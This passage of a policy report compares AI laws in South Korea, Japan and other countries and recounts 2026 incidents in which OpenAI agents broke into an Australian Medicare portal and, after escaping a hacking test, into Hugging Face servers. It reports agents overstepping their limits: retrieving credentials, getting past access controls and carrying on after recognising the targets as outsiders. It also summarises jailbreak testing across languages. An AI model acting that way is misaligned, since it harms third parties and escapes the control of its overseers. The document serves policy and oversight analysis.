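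The draft also treats companies that adapt other people's models more strictly than the EU does. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^25 while adapting it. The total, 1.05 × 10^26, exceeds the Korean threshold. If the change counted as "substantial", a term the draft doesn't define, the second company alone would bear the duty. Under the EU's one-third rule, the original developer would generally keep its duties and the second company would not take them on. BSA points out that the second company might know little about how the first one trained the model.

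### Who checks the company

Under Article 32, a company assesses its own model and sends the results to the ministry. The article does not require an outside evaluator or auditor. The company doesn't have to publish the results, so researchers and foreign governments may never see them. Another article supports independent verification and certification, but both are voluntary.

Article 40 lets the minister investigate suspected breaches by demanding documents and sending staff into a company's premises, and order the company to stop or correct a violation. An earlier submission, BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령 (안)에 관한 의견서* (2025), objected to these on-site inspections. However, an inspector who visits an American developer's premises in Seoul is likely to find a sales and support office, because the model weights, test results and safety staff will usually be in the United States.

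The act may also not cover models that a company uses only in-house. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told a forum in November that the definition of a regulated business depends on "providing" AI (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang gave the example of a bank that screens borrowers with its own AI and argues that it provides loans, not AI. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not say that the bank would be exempt. An AI developer could make the same argument about an unreleased model that automates its research.

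At the same forum, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, said that when an agent causes an accident, the act did too little to divide responsibility between the model's developer and the company running it, or to compensate victims. Jeong wanted records that would let investigators reconstruct what the agent did.

### The local representative and the fine

The act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a representative there if it meets any one of three tests, listed in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026):

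- global annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($681 million)
- sales in South Korea of at least 10 billion won
- at least 1 million daily users in South Korea

OpenAI and Google already met the criteria in January. The representative files the results of the safety work with the ministry, and the law treats the representative's breaches as the company's own. BSA objected to this liability and to counting global revenue, which can bring in a company with few Korean customers. But counting global revenue makes sense for frontier models, because the danger a model poses to Koreans doesn't depend on how many of them subscribe to it.

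The fine is far too small to influence a frontier developer. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine of up to 30 million won: failing to tell users about AI, failing to name a representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the safety duty therefore risks no fine until it also disobeys an order. The maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just 1 trillion won a year, and the EU can fine such a company a thousand times as much.

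The ministry has also suspended most enforcement until at least January 22, 2027. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* reports that the ministry will investigate or fine a company during this period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The ministry has said it may extend the period, depending on international standards and the market.

The small fine suits the law's aim of encouraging compliance without driving companies away. Large companies often follow rules on their lawyers' advice, and naming a representative costs little. But a developer that wanted to hide an alarming test result could easily afford the maximum fine.

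### The Korean institute and access to American models

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, before the legislature passed the AI Basic Act, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body, and Article 12 of the act now gives it a legal basis. Much of its work supports Korean companies. In July 2026, for example, it published a Korean guide to the EU's Code of Practice (인공지능안전연구소's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026)). Korean developers that want to sell in Europe may have to meet the EU's stricter standard anyway.

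The Korean government did some testing after Anthropic announced Mythos. Bae wrote in April that officials had checked the cyber abilities of "the latest model" and found that simple prompting was enough to get it to search for vulnerabilities and plan attacks. ZDNet Korea identified the model as Mythos in its headline, but the quoted passage doesn't name it, and Anthropic had limited access to Mythos to about 40 organizations. Bae relied on the British institute's published results for details of what Mythos could do, which suggests that Korean officials had not tested it in comparable depth.

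The American export controls in June made this dependence a political issue. On July 16, President Lee Jae-myung told ministers to plan as if South Korea would lose access to Mythos. He compared the country to a household that relies on someone else to guard its gate, and warned that the guard might take offense, throw the gate open and leave. The government planned to build a specialized security model within the year and later a frontier model comparable to Mythos.

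A domestic model would help defend Korean networks, but the institute couldn't use it to find out what an American model could do. Article 32 doesn't help with that either, because the ministry receives a company's results, not the model. Bae has talked of joining, through the institute, Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos with selected organizations, but access would again depend on the company and the US government.

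### Planning in Seoul

South Korea's government is in the early stages of planning for superintelligence. The presidential AI strategy committee approved seven task forces on November 6, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). One has until June 2027 to find ten ways to strengthen the national AI plan for an age of superintelligence. Another must prepare at least three scenarios by March 2027 for complex failures at AI data centers and recovery from them. The data center scenarios are closer to an emergency plan than anything the British or American governments have published on that subject, but they may deal only with ordinary outages and cyberattacks.

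South Korea's science ministry has less than 30 billion won for AI safety and trust in its 2027 budget, compared with more than 6 trillion won for performance and infrastructure, according to a lawmaker's figures (박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). Bae said in September that the country was in no position to slow down, and spoke of taking responsibility for speed.

Members of the National Assembly have proposed stronger rules. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills between June 22 and August 3 to amend the act. Kim Seong-won, of the conservative People Power Party, and nine colleagues want the state to be able to designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. That might let officials cover a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, as the EU can. A Democratic Party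 bill would require companies to set an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

These were only bills in August, and under its new principles the strategy committee doesn't favor adding many duties. It wants ministries to clarify existing standards for companies and to amend current laws before writing new ones, except possibly in defense and national security, which the act doesn't cover. It would support fast legislation if misuse of AI created a real danger to life or basic rights that existing law couldn't handle.

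### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, chaired by the prime minister, and required a national AI plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025. The act mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as dangers of misused AI, but not loss of control or extinction. It has no compute threshold and doesn't require developers to write safety frameworks.

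Article 16 of Japan's AI act lets the government gather information, analyze cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and then give companies guidance and advice. Under Article 7, businesses are to cooperate with government measures. The act sets no fine for refusing to cooperate, but officials can publicize what they find, and a company may care a good deal about a public rebuke from the government.

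In its 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI, drawn up under Japan's presidency, the G7 asks developers to consider the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Japan's guidelines for AI businesses incorporate the code, but neither is legally binding.

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, with its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. The institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it needs the developer's permission to test one. The same is true of its British counterpart, which has much more experience testing frontier models.

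### The case for cooperation

Japanese officials argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date and could discourage companies in a country that has been slow to adopt AI. A white paper from the communications ministry found that about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI in the 2024 fiscal year, against 69% in the United States and 81% in China. The government also argues that laws on crime, privacy and copyright already punish many of the harms AI can cause, so a new law should fill gaps in information and coordination. Companies may also talk more openly to officials who can't fine them.

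The argument is reasonable for everyday uses of AI, where mistakes are usually small enough to learn from. It works less well for catastrophes, because punishing someone afterward is no use if the harm is irreversible. Openness also depends on developers seeing some benefit in it, and they have the most reason to withhold the findings that officials most need.

Japan's approach had an early test in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people. The government asked X, the social network that offers Grok, to improve its safeguards, and said it would consider other measures if X didn't. X restricted the feature that month. But British and other regulators with the power to impose penalties were investigating at the same time, so the case is weak evidence that Japan's request alone would have been enough.

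Japan still relies on codes rather than penalties. The law firm newsletter *AI View* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) reported in September that the country had adopted a code of principles for developers and providers of generative AI. In a December 2025 draft, the government asked companies to follow principles on transparency and intellectual property or explain why they did not. These principles should help publishers and artists but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

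Access to models has been harder to get. In September no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so Japan's cooperative approach could not have secured it for the Japanese institute. South Korea's binding law didn't help either, because it doesn't give the ministry a right to access models. South Korea also doesn't offer good evidence that penalties work better than cooperation, since it has yet to impose them in ordinary cases.

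### One model in Seoul and Tokyo

Suppose a San Francisco company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it in both countries on March 1, 2027. The company has 5 trillion won in revenue and 3 million daily users in South Korea. Assume also that the Korean grace period has ended and the ministry has adopted its August draft unchanged.

In South Korea, the company must have a local representative, tell users they are dealing with AI, and label what the model generates. If the ministry finds that the model meets all three conditions, the company must also assess and reduce its risks, set up a system for handling accidents, and file the results through its representative. The company doesn't need permission to release the model. Japan's AI Promotion Act doesn't require the company to file anything.

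At 9 a.m. on Monday, April 5, the company learns that an agent running on the model has broken into hospitals in Busan and Osaka and copied patients' records. The Korean draft requires a first report by 9 a.m. on April 6. If the company files it that morning, an account of its initial response is due by April 13. The final report, covering the cause, the damage and how the company will prevent a repeat, is due by April 21. BSA considers the first and last deadlines too short. The first is strict, at half the EU Code's shortest deadline, but a company can report within a day that something has gone wrong, even if it doesn't yet know why.

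In Japan, privacy law would require the hospital to report the data breach, but the AI Promotion Act wouldn't require the developer to report that its model was responsible. Officials might therefore learn of the theft without learning which model carried it out.

The two governments have different options if the company doesn't cooperate:

| What the company does | Seoul | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Names no local representative | Fine of up to 30 million won | Nothing; the act requires none |
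| Files no safety results | Demand documents, inspect Korean premises, order a correction, then fine up to 30 million won | Ask for information and give advice |
| Hides the April break-in | Investigate and order a report, with the same maximum fine for disobeying the order | Investigate with the company's cooperation and publish the findings |
| Refuses to let the national institute test the model | No clear power to compel it | No power to compel it |

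The South Korean government could argue that its power to order a company to stop a violation lets it make the company suspend the service. But unlike the EU's act, the Korean act doesn't spell out a power to withdraw a model, and a company that defied the order would face only the same small fine. Both governments could stop their own agencies from buying the company's products. That might hurt the company more than the Korean fine, but it wouldn't give either institute access to the model.

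### Singapore, India, Canada and Brazil

The other four countries have less binding law on frontier models than South Korea:

| Country | Main legal step | Catastrophic risk | Power to obtain a frontier model for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and an institute | Covered in research, not by a legal duty | None specific to AI |
| India | Voluntary guidelines from November 2025 and an institute | Guidelines mention loss of control | None specific to AI |
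| Canada | An institute; the main bill lapsed in January 2025 | Part of the institute's research | None under the lapsed bill |
| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 and sent to the lower house | Systemic risk, defined mainly through fundamental rights | None unless the bill becomes law |

Singapore has the most developed voluntary system of the four. Its AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, works on testing methods. In January 2026, the government published a framework for AI agents that recommends limiting what an agent can access and having a person approve important steps. Foreign developers can ignore the framework without penalty. Singapore gains influence mainly by offering a trusted place for American, Chinese and other researchers to meet.

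On March 1, 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to the public. Startups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. In January 2025, the ministry announced a safety institute, built as a network of universities and other partners. The November guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents but rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. India's enormous number of AI users gives it considerable bargaining power, but it has not used that power to demand access to models.

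Canada came closer to compulsory audits. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company suspected of breaking the rules to hire an independent auditor. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The country's safety institute had opened two months earlier, with C$50 million over five years, and started work without those powers to support it.

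Brazil's bill would give the country's data protection authority a central role and allow fines of up to 50 million reais for each violation. It would also place extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The bill defines that risk mainly in terms of fundamental rights, so it would need more detailed rules to clearly require developers to test for risks from biological weapons or loss of control.

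All four governments, like Britain's, depend on the developer and the US government for early access to closed American models. Canada has the closest security ties with the United States of the four, but the June export controls made no exception for Canadians.

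## AI agent incidents that crossed borders in 2026

Australia, like India and Canada, has an AI safety institute but no law on frontier models. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running in-house broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance program. OpenAI noticed in August and told the agency in September. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. No injuries are known from any of these cases, which is largely why the reporting laws then in force barely covered them.

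### A search for skin-medicine figures

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces most of the company's account, describes the agent as an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and ran without its full safeguards. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregate data. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

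OpenAI's agents also used three other Australian government sites. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said at first that these interactions appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI later said that agents had retrieved settings and survey statistics from Victoria's health department that may not have been public. Agents also obtained internal logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

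Most of the dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament in November, summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
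| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches the public | 97 |

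TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports the September 15 notice to the directorate. It counts 84 days from the breach to the email because it uses an American date for one and an Australian date for the other.

For 54 of the 97 days, apparently nobody knew about the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident led the company to re-examine billions of old training and test runs. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During that time, Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

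The email, sent to a public inbox for tips about software flaws, reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But OpenAI's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, but an agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords and keys.

The Australian government was responsible for the last 14 days. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

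OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Information Age reported that Albanese stressed that the portal was not sensitive but still called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

### What Australian law required

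In its December 2025 AI plan, the Australian government dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. It chose to rely on existing privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety laws, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported. Some lawyers welcomed this because AI has so many uses that one new statute might fit few of them well.

Existing laws did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. Australian firms must disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Some operators of critical infrastructure must also report cyber incidents, a minister said in CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. But these duties fall on the organization that suffers the intrusion, and Services Australia had not noticed it. Privacy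 law requires notice only when a breach involves personal information. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

A 72-hour reporting deadline starting on August 12 would have required OpenAI to report by August 15, which was 26 days before it sent the email.

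Services Australia couldn't have forced disclosure. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency's own plans note it has no legal authority to make third parties tell it about breaches involving credentials it issued. Federal auditors found that the agency itself took at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator after becoming aware of them. OpenAI's 29 days look less exceptional in comparison, though OpenAI was the intruder.

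The criminal law is hard to apply to an AI agent because the Criminal Code's offense of unauthorized access requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorized. The agent isn't a person, and there is no sign that OpenAI's staff knew what it was doing. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report carried by HeadTopics, says the agent broke no current law, though no court has ruled on that. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

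### What the safety institute could do

Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$30 million to monitor AI harms and advise the government. It tests models and shares its findings with ministers and regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. It has no statutory powers, so it could not require OpenAI to provide the model, the records of the run or an explanation.

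A voluntary testing agreement like Britain's probably wouldn't have helped either, because such agreements mainly cover models about to be released, and this one was for internal use only. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*) that tests should examine how an agent pursues a task as well as whether it succeeds. The Medicare case supports her, since a test that checked only the final answer would have passed an agent that broke in and returned the right figure.

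The Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation of the government's systems. Investigators can use those systems to establish what the agent did, but OpenAI holds the records of the agent's reasoning in the United States. The company offered a briefing and "supporting evidence". Any Australian check on the model itself therefore depended on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation.

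### Hugging Face and Anthropic in July

The July intrusion was technically more serious, and OpenAI dealt with it much faster. Agents escaped a test environment while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents began using other people's Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers over the following days. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and disclosed it publicly on July 21.

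The July incident was publicly disclosed two days after it was discovered, compared with 43 days in the Medicare case. OpenAI had less choice about disclosure in July because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating, whereas the victim in the Medicare case had noticed nothing.

Treating July 19 as the date of discovery also favors the company. An internal team had seen some of the agents' unauthorized behavior in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp its significance. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives a company more time if internal warnings don't reach the right people.

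OpenAI says in its accounts that it contacted Hugging Face, outside security advisers and affected services, but it doesn't mention telling any government before it told the public. On July 30, Soares quoted a European association of small technology firms that called Europe's response "silence". The next day, ten days after OpenAI's part in the attack became public, the European Commission said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it of their incidents.

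OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to investigate how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face case, and they published their own report on August 26. That is closer to an independent evaluation than anything Australia has obtained, but OpenAI chose the investigators, and no law required it to give them access.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) described the Hugging Face attack as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's production systems. The Medicare breach had happened three weeks earlier, but OpenAI had not yet found it in its own records when legislators in Europe and America debated the "first" such incident in July.

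### Whether anyone had to report

California's law and the EU's AI Act both applied to OpenAI by June 2026. Neither clearly required it to report the Medicare breach:

| Rule | Status that summer | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Almost certainly not reportable | Arguable |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | In force, with fines possible from August 2 | No | Probably not |
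| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, signed by OpenAI and Anthropic | Doubtful | Probably reportable |
| New York and Illinois laws | Enacted or awaiting signature, not in force | Almost certainly not reportable | Arguable |
| Australian law | No duty on developers | No | No |

Because no one was injured, whether California required OpenAI to report the incidents depended mainly on whether the models had deceived the company. The Medicare agent got around a website's restrictions, but OpenAI hasn't reported that the agent deceived it. The Hugging Face agents evaded OpenAI's own controls during a test of hacking ability, which is not obviously a test "designed" to provoke deception. OpenAI could argue that these agents broke rules without deceiving anyone. If the deception clause did apply, the report was due in early August. The state keeps such reports confidential,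 so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property, and the Medicare breach had none of these. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which fits the Hugging Face attack well, and the first report on that attack would have been due by about July 25. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack alongside an unreleased model, which makes it harder to argue that all of it was research outside the Act. OpenAI could make that argument more confidently about the Medicare breach, because the model involved never went on sale.

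The same tests apply to Anthropic's three intrusions. Without an injury or enormous damage, California could require a report only under its deception clause. In Europe, whether a report was required would depend on how serious each breach was and whether the model was on the market.

Even if the breach had been reportable, the Australian government might not have learned of it any sooner. California's emergency office has no clear permission to send reports to foreign governments, and the EU's AI Act was not written as a way to warn countries outside the EU.

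### How a serious breach stays below the thresholds

Catastrophic-risk thresholds are based on deaths and dollar losses. A break-in is mainly evidence of what a model can do and is inclined to do, and the harm depends heavily on what the model finds. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics. If the same agent had used the same methods on a database of patient records, it would have done far more damage without being any more dangerous a model.

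Even then, the incident might not have met California's $1 billion property damage threshold for a "catastrophic risk". In 2022, human hackers stole personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million customers of Medibank, an Australian insurer, in one of the worst data thefts in the country's history. If an AI agent did the same, the loss would have to average more than $103 per customer to exceed the threshold, and it isn't clear that stolen medical information counts as property damage at all.

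A high threshold makes sense for deciding which companies must write safety frameworks, since it limits the duty to dangers that justify the cost. It works badly for incident reports. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they reveal the same faults as collisions. A rule for AI could require a report whenever a model enters a third party's system without permission, whatever it does there.

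### A faulty test or a loss of control

OpenAI attributes the two incidents mostly to the conditions under which it ran the models. Its statement on Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. It later reported that the models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The company had also left out safeguards it uses in its products. When it tested the models again with ChatGPT's usual setup, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

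That is good evidence that the setup mattered, but the setup explains the Hugging Face incident better than the Medicare one. The Hugging Face agents were in a hacking test in July and attacked the wrong target. The Medicare agent was working on a question about skin medicines, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. Albanese said it "didn't accept ‘no’ for an answer".

Critics saw the incident as a loss of control. Executives at other AI companies demanded more details within days of OpenAI's first statement. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* was how the model had rationalized its behavior. OpenAI's August report partly answered this question and conceded much of the critics' case. Some agents recognized that they were attacking outsiders and refused to continue, while others recognized this and carried on. OpenAI called the incident a "warning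 shot" and wrote that its models now make loss-of-control incidents possible.

Whether either case was a loss of control depends on the definition. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s strict standard, nobody has a clear way to regain control. Neither case meets that standard, because OpenAI could still stop the runs once it knew about them. The EU Code's test is whether humans can "reliably" direct a model as well as shut it down. For 54 days, nobody at OpenAI appears to have known that its agent had entered a foreign government's portal, which is hard to call reliable direction.

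### The rules Australia proposes

The Australian government was moving toward regulation before it heard about the breach. In July 2026 it created an Office of AI to oversee national standards, and its priorities that month included a legal duty of care for digital services, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026). In October the Signals Directorate's annual report listed the "unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" among new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

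On November 10, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. The government published the recommendations but not the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the most important ones:

- The government should consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents".
- It should explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks.
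- Officials should consider a "failure to prevent" offense for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm.

Albanese also promised a new AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties. The government is considering six duties for AI companies: keeping systems secure throughout development and deployment, managing serious risks, notifying Australia quickly of incidents, allowing independent evaluation, publishing safety frameworks, and keeping up with new standards. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the plans for breach reporting and independent checks of frontier models.

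The 18 recommendations Australia accepted are not law, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. National AI standards due by the end of 2026 should specify how companies notify the government, which might prevent the next warning from being sent to a public inbox.

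The proposed reporting rule has no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover a breach like the one in June. But its wording may be too broad, because models constantly misbehave in small ways during training, and a regulator that received reports of every instance would soon stop reading them. Unauthorized entry into someone else's system would be a clearer trigger. The rule would also need to require companies to monitor for incidents, since they can't report the ones they miss.

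Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants AI company leaders to face criminal liability because he says the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. But criminal penalties could discourage a company from searching its old records as OpenAI did, which is a good reason to protect companies that report promptly.

Australia has some leverage over American developers because OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in what would be some of the country's largest data centers, which were still awaiting government clearance in September. Independent evaluation will be harder to enforce. Evaluators would need the model, and prosecutors trying to show that a company failed to take reasonable steps would need its internal records. Both are likely to be in the United States, where the government blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June. The US government has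 already objected to Australia's social media rules. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thinks Australian ministers either expect no American backlash over AI or have decided that voters' concerns matter more.

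## Joint testing and other international arrangements

After the Medicare breach, Australia had no international body to turn to, because none can make a developer hand over a model or open its records. Above the national level there are only a network of government testing institutes, a set of company promises, a human rights treaty, two United Nations bodies and a series of summits:

| Arrangement | Legal force | Catastrophic risk | Right to inspect a developer |
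|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes (2024) | Forum without powers | Some work on testing methods | None |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Voluntary promises | Central subject | None; companies choose what to share |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Treaty, binding only on states that ratify it | Only through harm to rights, democracy or the rule of law | None for foreign or international officials |
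| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Advisory | The panel can study it, outside military uses | None |
| India summit declaration (2026) | Voluntary | Marginal | None |

### The network of institutes

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024. CSIS named Germany and Italy as possible members, but neither has joined. India has a safety institute but has not joined either.

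China is the most important country missing from the network, since only the United States builds more frontier models. American officials take part in it partly to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), so they are unlikely to welcome China.

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), members "plan" to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and help for countries with less expertise. They also plan to share results "as appropriate", so any institute can withhold a troubling result. The statement gives the institutes no authority over developers.

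At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for joint research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. The research agenda did not cover weapons or loss of control. The largest first-year contribution was $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years and Australia about $1.4 million a year. Foundations and a fund backed by AI developers offered the rest.

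In San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States had been the first chair, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety", as the American and British institutes had already done. It also describes the work more accurately, since the network's main products have been three joint tests and a guide to testing.

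### The first test: one model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on public benchmarks for grade-school math, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and knowledge in 14 languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, members knew the math and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to find out whether different governments would get the same result.

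The teams' results on the math problems differed at first. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text they let the model write before cutting it off. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

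The reading scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently, which no correction could remove. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions and got 73.3 and 77.5, respectively. None of these scores is wrong, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, which matters more for judging a danger.

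If a law had set its limit at 75, the model would have passed in London and failed in Washington and Singapore.

Only the American team ran the language benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had written its worked examples in English, and members concluded that native speakers should help prepare later tests.

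### The second test: ten languages and an AI judge

Every member except the United States took part in the second exercise, which tested two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as the exercise's leaders. The testers wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

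Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. A third AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked its grades.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, without identifying which model was which. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably.

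The AI grader was less reliable than the testers needed. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, it mistakenly accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the requested help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

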